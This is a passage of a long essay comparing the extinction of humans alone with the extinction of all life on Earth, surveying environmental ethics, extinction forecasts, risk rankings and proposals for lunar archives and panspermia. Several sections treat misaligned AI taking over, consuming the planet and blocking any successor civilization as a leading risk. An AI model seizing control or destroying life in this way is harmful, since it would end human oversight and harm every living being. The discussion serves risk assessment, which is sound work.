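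The reduction implies an *rqd* of between 0.25 and 0.39, which would make sterilizing extinction 1.3 to 1.6 times as bad as human-only extinction. The commenter spent only a couple of minutes on the model and said that nobody should take the result seriously. One problem is that the model assumes no catastrophe would reduce the chance of a successor. Misaligned AI accounts for about 10 of Ord's 16 percentage points, and an AI that had taken over would probably prevent any other species from building a civilization. If the reduction applies only to the other 6 points, the total falls to between 13.7 and 14.5 percent. This still assumes that none of the other catastrophes would reduce a successor's chance, but Ord's total includes some that humans survive, such as a permanent dictatorship that might never let another species take its place.

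## Does the end of all life matter apart from the future it prevents?

The figures above count other species only as possible ancestors of a civilization. But most people would mind the death of every whale and oak tree even if they knew no second civilization would ever evolve. In that case, and if nobody ever came from space either, human-only extinction would still leave animals and plants to live on for perhaps another billion years, while sterilizing extinction would leave nothing alive. Whether sterilizing extinction would then be worse depends on what can matter once people are gone.

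### The last man

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last survivor of a collapsed world, who tries to kill "every living thing, animal or plant". He may do it painlessly, and he harms no other person because there are none and never will be. Routley thought he still acts wrongly. The last man turns human-only extinction into something close to sterilizing extinction, though he probably could not reach the microbes deep in the crust.

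Routley was attacking the principle that people may do as they wish if they neither harm others nor do themselves irreparable harm. As Lamb (2018) lays out the argument in *The Last Man*, the principle is wrong because it implies that the last man does nothing wrong, when in fact he does. Routley believed that this principle lay at the core of Western ethics and concluded that we need a new ethic. Lamb points out that the example alone doesn't show what that ethic should contain. Richard and Val Routley explained the wrong only later, by saying that the last man destroys things of value.

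The last man seems to kill for the sake of it, so his real fault might be his motive. Routley's second case removes that explanation by giving people ordinary reasons to destroy nature. Radiation has left a large population unable to have children. These last people humanely kill all the wild animals, empty the seas of fish and replace the forests with quarries and plantations, for reasons such as meeting reasonable needs or keeping busy so that they don't brood on their extinction. Routley thought they also behave badly. This is harder to accept, because nature's value now has to outweigh real benefits to people, and few would blame the last people for fishing if they were hungry.

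The last man is hard to condemn under human-centred ethics. Immanuel Kant thought that cruelty to a dog was wrong because it could make someone cruel to people, but the last man has no people left to be cruel to. Don Mannison, one of Routley's early critics, accepted that human-centred ethics permits the killing and saw no reason to change it. He thought that a world without anyone to value things contains no value. He asked what Routley could say to people who did not share the feeling that the last man does wrong. This challenge is fair, because we formed our feelings about destroying forests in a world where destroying them usually hurts someone.

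Robert Elliot suggested that one traditional theory could give grounds to condemn the last man. Some utilitarians value the satisfaction of a desire even if no one is around to enjoy it. If Routley wanted mountain ash trees to be standing in 2078, their standing then has some value even if he is dead. Many people today want nature to outlive us, so on this theory sterilizing extinction would be somewhat worse. Routley disliked making the survival of blue whales depend on what people want, which may depend on what they have seen on television. On this theory, the last man's own wish for everything to die would also count.

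Other utilitarians count only experiences. Peter Singer gives equal weight to the similar interests of any being that can feel pleasure or pain, but he thinks plants, rivers and species matter only for their effects on such beings. If he is right, and if we ignore what might evolve later, a catastrophe that leaves only bacteria is as bad as one that kills every cell. Whether either catastrophe is worse than the extinction of humans alone depends on how good the animals' lives would have been.

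In *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, Routley and Routley compare restricting morality to humans to a club that admits only tall people with blond hair and blue eyes. They consider about 30 traits that might justify the restriction, from using tools to making jokes. They argue that no trait is both shared by all humans and no other species and able to justify treating everything else as a mere tool. They think that including all sentient creatures is less arbitrary but still wrongly reduces value to the interests of those who do the valuing. People seem able to value things that bring them no benefit, as when someone leaves money to protect a forest they will never visit. This shows that people can care about a forest for its own sake, but it doesn't show that the forest would matter if nobody had ever cared about it.

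### Two worlds that nobody sees

The last man is guilty of something, but extinction can also happen without a culprit, as in an asteroid strike. To compare the two kinds of extinction as outcomes, we need a case that leaves guilt out. G. E. Moore had described one in *Principia Ethica* in 1903. He imagined a world as beautiful as possible and another that was "simply one heap of filth", neither of which any human could ever see. Moore thought it better that the beautiful world should exist, and concluded that beauty has some value of its own. To find out what a thing is worth in itself, he imagined that nothing else existed, which he called the method of isolation.

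Even then, Moore thought that unseen beauty had negligible value compared with someone's appreciation of it. By 1942 he had given up the view and held that nothing could be good unless somebody was having some experience.

Moore's example gives only limited support for preferring a living Earth to a sterile one. His beautiful world had mountains, rivers, the sea, trees, sunsets, the stars and the moon, and only the trees would die in a sterilizing extinction. Someone who thinks a sterile Earth would be much worse than a living one must therefore value life itself or the experiences of animals, not just scenery. Even the later Moore could prefer the living Earth if its animals had good experiences. Scenery would matter more to the comparison if an AI had covered the planet in factories.

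### Organisms, species and ecosystems

Biocentrists believe that every living thing has value in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* (2002) describes Paul Taylor's version, in which each animal, plant and microbe has a good of its own that events can promote or damage. For example, a tree can flourish or sicken even though it feels nothing. Taylor thinks all organisms have equal worth and that we owe each of them respect. Robin Attfield agrees that they all have value but thinks some, such as persons, have more than others.

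On either version, sterilizing extinction is far worse than human-only extinction. On Taylor's, it may be absurdly worse, since a handful of fertile soil can contain more bacteria than there are people on Earth. Taylor could reply that we owe respect to each organism individually and shouldn't add up their worth. Critics make the more basic objection that HIV may also have a good of its own, but this gives us no reason to help it thrive.

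Ecocentrists value wholes, such as species and ecosystems. The forester Aldo Leopold judged actions by whether they preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community". Holmes Rolston argued that a species is usually worth more than its individual members, because its loss ends genetic possibilities and shows disrespect for the processes that create living things. Human-only extinction ends one species out of millions, while sterilizing extinction ends all of them and stops evolution. Microbes matter too, because if they survive, some lineages continue.

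J. Baird Callicott once went further and placed all intrinsic value in the biotic community, so that a deer was worth only what it contributed to the whole. He thought we ought to cull deer if doing so protected the community. Critics pointed out that the same reasoning applies to people, and Tom Regan called it "environmental fascism". Callicott later gave individuals intrinsic value as well and put duties to human communities ahead of most duties to nature. Human extinction could be good under his early theory, but not easily under the later one, which still implies that the end of all life would be much worse than human extinction.

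The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement (VHEMT) welcomes human extinction, provided that people choose it by having no more children. Its slogan is "May we live long and die out". Its first newsletter, *These EXIT Times* (1991), presents this choice as an act of love for all life that would leave other creatures free to live, die and perhaps evolve. The newsletter calls killing people immoral, rejects war and epidemics as solutions, and describes those who want to exterminate all life as "misdirected".

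Only the mildest catastrophes on the ladder could bring about what VHEMT hopes for. The newsletter notes that war often harms other species more than it harms people, and an asteroid that killed every human would bring nature no relief. Even a peaceful human extinction has a drawback for anyone who values the biosphere, because no other species can deflect an asteroid or try to keep the planet cool as the Sun brightens. But no other species is likely to build an AI that consumes the planet either, so an ecocentrist's view of human extinction should depend partly on whether humanity seems more likely to protect the biosphere or to destroy it in this way.

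### If wild animals mostly suffer

Brian Tomasik, a co-founder of the Center on Long-Term Risk, disagrees with VHEMT's picture of a world without people as a natural paradise. He expects mostly hunger, cold, disease and fear. In *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*, he argues that suffering plausibly outweighs happiness in nature because many animals have tens or hundreds of young at a time, most of which die early and often painfully. On his website, Reducing Suffering, he writes that human extinction would not end violence and starvation, and would probably increase how much of both wild animals endure.

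Tomasik (2016) argues in *Humanity's Net Impact on Wild-Animal Suffering* that people reduce the number of wild animals by destroying habitats. He starts from about 10¹⁸ insects alive at any time and cautiously assumes that people have reduced the number by 10 percent. That prevents 10¹⁷ insect-years of life each year, or about 14 million per person. Farming has the opposite effect because it creates animals that suffer. But when Tomasik weights animals by their number of neurons, he finds that the insects people prevent outweigh the livestock they raise by about 30 to 1.

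The result depends heavily on how much each kind of animal counts. If an animal counts in proportion to its body mass, cattle alone nearly cancel the reduction in insects. The effects also roughly cancel if only mammals and birds count. Tomasik supposes that people prevent 50 billion wild mammals and birds from existing and keep 24 billion on farms, where each suffers about twice as much.

He also doubts the data on wildlife decline. Many surveys average the percentage change in each species, so if the number of elephants fell by 80 percent and the number of mice stayed the same, the average would show a 40 percent decline even though the total number of animals had barely changed. Surveys of flying insects may miss mites and other small animals in the soil. One study he cites found that changes in land use have cut worldwide plant growth, which feeds all these animals, by only about 5 percent.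 Tomasik's conclusion that people reduce wild suffering is tentative and could easily be wrong.

Sterilizing extinction would have a much larger effect, whether good or bad. On Tomasik's figures, human-only extinction might add 10¹⁷ insects to the world, while sterilizing extinction would remove all 10¹⁸, a loss of 10²⁷ insect-years over a billion years. Insects outnumber people by more than 100 million to one, so even if each counted for a millionth as much as a person, together they would matter about 100 times as much as everyone alive. Losing them would be by far the greater part of the immediate harm if their lives are good, and an equally large benefit if their lives are bad, but it would be neither if insects feel nothing.

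Five writers on the Effective Altruism Forum, who had agreed in advance to argue against Brauner and Grosse-Holz's case for reducing extinction risk, applied this to the two kinds of extinction. If most wild lives are bad and would stay bad, they argued, the end of all life could be good and the death of humans alone would be bad, which reverses the biocentric ranking. Their reason was that losing only humans would remove the one species that might someday relieve the suffering, while the suffering continued.

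The five doubted that people would ever provide this relief, since many who love nature oppose interfering with it. People might even take wild animals to other planets. Tomasik shares the worry, and thinks the first priority should be to ensure that future human intelligence prevents wild-animal suffering instead of multiplying it. Four of the five still thought reducing extinction risk was at least 50 percent likely to be good. The fifth put the likelihood at 30 percent for reducing extinction risk and changing nothing else, but at 75 percent for the work people actually do, largely because making AI safer also reduces the risk of extreme suffering.

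The premise that wild lives are bad is much less certain than the arithmetic. Nobody knows how many hours of quiet grazing would make up for five minutes of being eaten alive, or how to compare an unhappy ant with a happy lion. High death rates among the young are weaker evidence of bad lives than they seem, because a fish larva that dies an hour after hatching may feel little or nothing. Deaths from predators are also often short compared with the lives they end. These points make it hard to justify confidence that wild lives are either good or bad on balance.

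The suffering of extinction matters less than one might expect. A catastrophe that killed every animal would cause a vast number of painful deaths, but those animals would all have died anyway, many just as painfully. Someone who thinks nature is mostly suffering would weigh one generation's deaths against the deaths of every later generation that the catastrophe prevented.

### Killing to end suffering

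Ending all life might be wrong even if it would reduce suffering. Regan argues that animals with beliefs, desires, memories and a sense of the future have a right to respectful treatment, whatever good might come of violating it. On this view, the last man acts wrongly, and so would anyone who did the same out of compassion. But a natural disaster violates nobody's rights, so someone who shares Regan's view needs another reason to regret one, such as the lives the animals would have gone on to enjoy.

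Negative utilitarians think we should minimize suffering, however much happiness we lose. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive will suffer at least a little before they die, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. Negative utilitarianism therefore seems to make it the ruler's duty to kill everyone, and most philosophers regard this as a reason to reject the theory.

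Smart's weapon kills only humans. If animals count and Tomasik's estimate is right, using it could increase suffering, so a negative utilitarian should not use it. To end suffering permanently, a weapon would have to destroy every creature that can feel and prevent others from evolving. This makes the objection even more serious, because negative utilitarianism prefers a permanently sterile planet to one with any suffering.

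A commenter on the forum post *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong* asked whether readers would press a button that painlessly ended all life in the universe. Another replied by asking whether classical utilitarians, who weigh happiness against suffering, would convert the whole universe, people included, into matter that felt as much pleasure as possible. The reply shows that other theories can also require killing everyone, but it doesn't make pressing the button any more acceptable.

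Other commenters noted that researchers who focus on suffering do not favor bringing about human extinction. They stress cooperation and nonviolence, and some hope that people will eventually relieve suffering elsewhere in the universe. These are good reasons not to press a button in the real world, where nobody could be sure what it would do. But a negative utilitarian who refused to press it would still have to think that a sterile Earth would be better.

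One of the five forum writers defended the less extreme view that happiness counts but can't make up for the worst suffering. The writer wouldn't accept a week of the worst possible torture in exchange for any amount of happiness. If being eaten alive is comparably bad, no number of contented animals could make nature good on balance. An opponent can point out that people accept tiny risks of terrible things whenever they walk to the store. The writer answered that people are bad at reasoning about tiny probabilities, so their habits are weak evidence. That is true, but intuitions about endless happiness may be just as unreliable.

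David Benatar reaches a similar ranking from the claim that coming into existence is always a harm. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen quotes Benatar's conclusion that it would be better if there were "no more people (and indeed no more conscious life)". Other opponents of procreation disagree about which beings a rule against births should cover. *Confessions of an Antinatalist Philosopher* (2024) discusses whether it should cover only humans, all sentient beings, all organic life or even conscious machines. A rule covering only humans leads to human-only extinction, while the wider rules favor something closer to sterilization. In an interview published by Qureshi and Wiblin, Mogensen said that we should take arguments of this kind seriously but remain committed to humanity's survival.

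### How the views rank the two outcomes

The table ignores any future civilization and the value of humanity in itself.

| View | If only humans die | What the death of other life adds | Worse outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only human interests matter | Everything of value is lost | Nothing, unless people's wish for nature to survive them counts | About equal, or sterilizing extinction |
| Experiences matter, and wild lives are good on balance | Human happiness is lost | A further loss, perhaps a far larger one | Sterilizing extinction |
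| Experiences matter, and wild lives are bad on balance | Human happiness is lost, and wild suffering may grow | An end to wild suffering | Human-only extinction |
| Negative utilitarianism | Human suffering ends, but wild suffering may grow | An end to all remaining suffering | Human-only extinction |
| Animals have rights | A killer would violate human rights | A killer would violate many animals' rights too | Sterilizing extinction if someone causes it; rights alone don't rank natural disasters |
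| Unseen beauty has value (early Moore) | Nobody appreciates beauty as humans did | Living beauty is lost, but mountains and seas remain | Sterilizing extinction, slightly |
| Biocentrism | One kind of organism is lost | Every other organism is lost | Sterilizing extinction, by far |
| Ecocentrism | One species is lost, and others may recover | All species and ecosystems are lost | Sterilizing extinction, by far |
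| VHEMT | A gain, if people choose it | The loss of everything the movement hopes to save | Sterilizing extinction, by far |
| Benatar's antinatalism | No more people come into existence | No other conscious beings come into existence either | Human-only extinction |

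## How should the distinction change the way risks are ranked and reduced?

Nearly every view in that table ranks human-only extinction and sterilizing extinction differently. Most assessments of extinction risk count only people, so they would not tell the two apart.

### What current forecasts measure

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) estimated the chances of several kinds of disaster. *The Extinction Tournament* defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 percent of people within five years, and an extinction as one that reduces the human population below 5,000. Neither definition takes other species into account. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent probability of AI causing extinction before 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 percent, but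 these forecasts don't show whether they expected any animals to survive.

A later project used the wider category of existential catastrophe, which Jhrosenberg defined in a forum comment as extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". This definition, which also leaves out non-human life, counts a collapse as unrecoverable if the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the human population below 1 million, for at least a million years.

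The RAND Corporation's 2025 report on AI is also only about human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND researcher Michael Vermeer asks whether an AI could kill every human. The routes to extinction that ConsumerAffairs lists from the report do not include runaway industry, which would be the most likely to kill all other life.

Public forecasting questions mostly have the same gap. On the forecasting site Metaculus, jzima (2017) asked *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* About 1,800 people answered, and their combined forecast is 1 percent. lbiii (2024) asked whether AI would cut the population below 5,000 by then, and the forecast is 2 percent. Extinction from AI can't be more likely than extinction from any cause, so the difference must come from the looser threshold or from different people answering.

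One Metaculus question, *If humanity goes extinct, will another intelligent civilization evolve* (2022), does cover what happens after extinction, and 93 forecasters put the chance of another civilization at 40 percent. But the question doesn't specify the cause of extinction, and the answer depends heavily on it. If forecasters thought that half of all extinctions would come from an AI that let no other species build a civilization, 40 percent overall would imply an 80 percent chance after extinctions from other causes.

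### A question about other life

Forecasters in a future tournament could estimate how likely each of these statements is to be true 100 years after the last human dies, assuming that death occurs before 2100.

- Great apes live in the wild.
- Mammals or birds live in the wild.
- Some animals or plants are alive.
- Some microbes are alive.
- An AI controls the planet and could stop another species from building a civilization.

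Forecasters would answer separately for engineered pandemics, nuclear war and misaligned AI. The last statement is needed because an AI might leave the forests alive and still close off the long-run future.

Nobody would be around after human extinction to check forecasts about which other species survived. Organizers could score forecasters on how well they predicted an expert panel's answers, although this rewards agreement rather than truth. They could also ask about disasters that people would survive, for example how many mammal species would disappear after a war that killed 10 percent of humanity.

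An Effective Altruism Forum user ran a poll on whether the next existential catastrophe would probably wipe out all animal sentience. The user expected a slight majority to say no, but had the impression that people who think AI will probably cause a catastrophe this century also expect it to kill all animals.

### How much would the ranking change?

The forum writer who sorted risks by how far they reach rated sterilizing extinction roughly three times as bad as human-only extinction. If half of AI catastrophes reached beyond humans, preventing one would be about twice as important as preventing an equally likely pandemic. The writer thinks nearly all would, which would make it about three times as important.

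More cautious assumptions about re-evolution give a smaller factor. The table applies several factors to Ord's estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, which are about 1 in 10 for misaligned AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. It assumes that every AI catastrophe rules out a successor and that no pandemic reduces a successor's chances. The table is only an illustration, because Ord's estimates include catastrophes that people survive.

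| How many times as bad sterilizing extinction is | Importance of AI relative to engineered pandemics |
|---|---|
| 1 (only human deaths count) | 3 |
| 1.02 (pessimistic case) | 3.1 |
| 1.25 (middle case) | 3.8 |
| 3 (the forum writer's figure) | 9 |
| 4.9 (optimistic case) | 15 |

AI comes first in every row, so the distinction doesn't change the order. It would change it only if the two risks were already close. Someone who thought a pandemic was twice as likely as AI to kill everyone should put AI first if the factor is three, but not if it is 1.25. Nuclear war also threatens more species than a human pathogen does, but Ord puts its risk at about 1 in 1,000. Even if nuclear war always ruled out a successor, the factor would have to exceed 33 for it to rank above engineered pandemics.

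Disagreements about probability are often larger than these factors. In the tournament, the AI experts' median estimate for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. Differences in cost-effectiveness may also matter more. If a million dollars removed twice as large a share of pandemic risk as of AI risk, that would outweigh a factor of 1.25.

A small factor could still affect how a funder divides a budget. Suppose two risks are equally likely, and the benefit of another dollar spent on either is inversely proportional to what the funder has already spent on it. If only human deaths count, each should get half the money. A factor of 1.25 raises the share for the more destructive risk to 56 percent, and a factor of three to 75 percent. People who value animals and plants for their own sake may want to give it an even larger share.

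The case for giving AI extra weight also depends on the AI's own future being worth little. If that future were worth 0.25 as much as the human one, Christiano's guess for unaligned AIs in general, a takeover would lose 0.75 of the human future's value, slightly less than the 0.80 lost to a human-only pandemic in the middle case. At 0.05, perhaps more likely for an AI that had killed everyone, the takeover would be about 1.2 times as bad as the pandemic.

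One forum commenter goes further and counts AIs as intelligent life from Earth, so an AI takeover wouldn't be an extinction. The commenter puts the chance that all such life dies out this century at around 1 percent, partly because machines could survive in places that would kill any animal. On this view, people should worry less about extinction and more about whether the change to artificial life goes well. That is reasonable if the machines' future could be good, but under this definition "extinction" no longer describes what most people fear from AI.

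### Are successors too uncertain to matter?

Aird thinks successors are too uncertain to make much difference to priorities. In his post for Convergence Analysis, he adds that other considerations seem far more relevant to decisions.

The numbers above mostly support him. In the middle case, the chance of a successor makes human-only extinction 20 percent less bad, which would change few decisions about whether to work on pandemics. But uncertainty is a reason to average over the possibilities, not to leave successors out. Averaging the pessimistic and optimistic cases gives a factor of 1.7, which is enough to matter when two projects are otherwise close.

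Another forum commenter argued that if intelligence would easily evolve again, it is probably not very hard to produce, so people may be able to build advanced AI sooner. Evidence for easy re-evolution would then raise the priority of AI risk, both because human-only risks would be less serious in comparison and because dangerous AI would be more likely to arrive soon. The commenter noted that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had discussed in 2012 how to account for the fact that observers exist only where intelligence has evolved.

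The inference about AI is also weak because evolution might reliably turn apes into engineers but need millions of years and an enormous number of animals to do it, a process no company could copy. The abilities of existing AI systems are also much better evidence of how hard AI is to build than anything we can learn from crows.

If AI is easy to build, a later species would probably build it too, and might die the same way. That risk would lower the later species' chance of surviving, which would make the two kinds of extinction more alike. Once humans were extinct, only a warning they had left behind could reduce the danger.

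### Messages for a later civilization

Christiano (2018) estimated in *Sending a message to the future* that spending about $10 million on such messages could make non-AI extinction about 1/300 less bad. In his 2019 interview with Wiblin and Harris, he said $100 million was more realistic, which would make each dollar a tenth as effective.

If the chance of non-AI extinction this century is 1 percent, making such an extinction 1/300 less bad is as good as cutting its probability by 1 in 30,000, or about 0.003 percentage points. Spending $100 million to prevent pandemics would do more good than that if it cut the chance of extinction by a larger amount.

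Wiblin recalled that the estimate assumed a one-percentage-point improvement in the later civilization's chance of survival. To reach 1/300, about a third of non-AI extinctions would have to lead to a civilization that found and understood the message. In the middle case, a civilization evolves 60 percent of the time, so more than half of those civilizations would have to find and understand it. That seems optimistic, and the estimate also assumes that their future would be as good as ours.

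Christiano suggests deciding what to write by asking what we would tell people in 1700. He would include advice on building institutions that don't kill everyone, a warning about AI alignment, and only the technologies that seem good on balance.

He expects that the hardest part will be getting anyone to look in the right place, since most of today's surface will erode or sink under new rock over hundreds of millions of years. The leading suggestion was to use a large magnetic anomaly in Russia, which a civilization could discover early and which plate tectonics is unlikely to shift. The builders could also bury thousands of copies, each with a map to the others.

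The finders would then have to understand a message from a different species. Wiblin thought a warning that experts had drafted for nuclear waste sites would only make people curious enough to dig. Christiano answered that a sign has to work with a few words, while this message could contain 100 million. It could explain 10,000 concepts, using a hundred pictures and a hundred sentences for each. Wolfram (2018), in *Showing Off to the Universe*, is less hopeful and calls designing such beacons a deep and "in some ways unsolvable" philosophical problem.

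Christiano also expects technology to be easier to explain than more abstract ideas, so the finders might understand our machines but miss our advice about how to survive them. He admits that it is hard to know how much good a message would do, and thinks work on AI risk is probably a better use of money for anyone who can find a way to do it.

### A library on the Moon

*Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity's Data on the Moon* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) proposes leaving the message on the Moon, which has no weather or drifting continents. Turchin and Denkenberger want it to last 100 million years, their rough estimate of how long another animal lineage would take to produce a civilization.

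At the erosion rates Turchin and Denkenberger cite, tiny meteorites would wear away only 2 to 4 cm of the Moon's surface in that time. Larger stones are a bigger danger, since a 1 kg meteorite hits any given 10-by-10-meter square about once every 25 million years. They therefore recommend burying the data a few meters down. A lander left on the surface would probably last only about 10 million years. One such lander, Odysseus, carried a data store to the Moon in February 2024, according to Astronomy's *How the Moon can save Earth*. The founders of the Arch Mission Foundation told Scientific American that they also want a library on the Moon that lasts for millions or billions of years.

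The finders would need a reason to dig, so Turchin and Denkenberger suggest making a pattern of craters that points to the spot. Each crater would have to be about 500 meters wide for the pattern to be visible from Earth through a telescope with a 1-meter mirror, and making one that size would take a nuclear weapon or a projectile weighing thousands of tons. One-ton projectiles could make craters 5 to 10 meters wide, but the finders would probably not see these until they had spacecraft. Humans landed on the Moon 24 years after first using nuclear weapons. A species that developed in the same order would find the library too late to be warned about those weapons, but perhaps in time to be warned about AI.

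Turchin and Denkenberger think 100 gigabytes could hold a large part of human culture and the genetic differences among thousands of people. They would also like a recorder that saved news from Earth every day, because people might not know what was going to kill them until the last few days. *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (2022) similarly recommends preserving records of conflict and neglected risks, so that a later civilization can avoid the same mistakes.

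Turchin and Denkenberger hope that the finders will also use the stored DNA to bring humans back, in return for the warnings. But the finders could read the warnings and do nothing, since nobody would be there to enforce the bargain. Turchin and Denkenberger also concede that reviving humans would probably add much less value than having a first civilization, because the finders could already settle the galaxy themselves. Revival would matter more to someone who agrees with Frick that a good successor can't make up for the loss of humanity.

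Adding less than a kilogram of disks to someone else's planned lander would cost around $1 million, but a single message sent this way would almost certainly never be found. A purpose-built lander with a drill could cost $1 billion. Turchin and Denkenberger don't claim that either is a better investment than other ways of reducing existential risk.

### Storing life away from Earth

The messages are useless if nothing evolves that can read them. The most direct protection against sterilizing extinction is to prevent the few things that could cause it, above all a misaligned AI. Some people have also proposed keeping a backup of life.

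The engineer Jekan Thanga and his colleagues want to store samples from 6.7 million species in one of the Moon's lava tubes, tunnels that molten rock left behind. According to Smithsonian Magazine, an elevator would lead down to storage modules that would keep seeds at −180°C and other samples even colder. In Live Science's *Scientists want to store DNA of 6.7 million species on the moon*, Thanga compares the plan to backing up a computer and says it would offer a chance to "hit a reset button" if a disaster destroyed the natural world or killed most people.

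A seed store on the Moon would be useful only if some people survived to plant the seeds, or if another civilization found it. The threats the team lists include a supervolcanic eruption and global nuclear war, neither of which could sterilize the planet. After such a disaster, the store could help survivors bring back lost species, which is worthwhile but doesn't protect against the end of all life. A misaligned AI that consumed the Earth could easily reach the Moon as well.

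Samples stored near the Moon's equator would also need constant refrigeration, because the ground half a meter down is about −20°C by Turchin and Denkenberger's figures. Some permanently shadowed craters near the poles are naturally colder than liquid nitrogen (−196°C). Even there, Turchin and Denkenberger see little hope that frozen samples would still be viable after 100 million years, partly because natural radioactivity in the tissue would damage them. A later civilization might read the DNA, but it would have to rebuild the organisms.

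### Sending microbes to other worlds

Microbes on another planet could reproduce and evolve without anyone's help. In 1973 the biologist Francis Crick and the chemist Leslie Orgel suggested that a distant civilization might have started life on Earth by deliberately sending microbes here, an idea they called directed panspermia. Humans could try to start life on other planets the same way.

Many stars last much longer than the Sun, so the microbes might have more time than life on Earth has left. If each hard step typically takes 10 billion years, photosynthetic bacteria would have about an 8 percent chance of producing a civilization on a planet that stayed habitable for 10 billion years, compared with 1 in 6,500 on a planet that stayed habitable for one billion.

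This assumes that the microbes arrive alive and can live there. A probe as fast as Voyager 1 would take more than 70,000 years to reach the nearest star, and radiation would damage its cargo throughout the trip. Mars is much closer, but it is cold and dry, with hardly any oxygen, so complex life would be unlikely to evolve there. A misaligned AI spreading from Earth might also reach the new colonies long before intelligent life evolved in them.

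Microbes from Earth could also wipe out life already on another planet, perhaps before anyone had discovered it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires countries to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds, and deliberately releasing bacteria on Mars would be hard to reconcile with that. Even if a planet were lifeless, the animals that eventually evolved there might mostly suffer, as Tomasik believes wild animals on Earth do. The people who sent the microbes would then have started billions of years of suffering that they had no way to stop.
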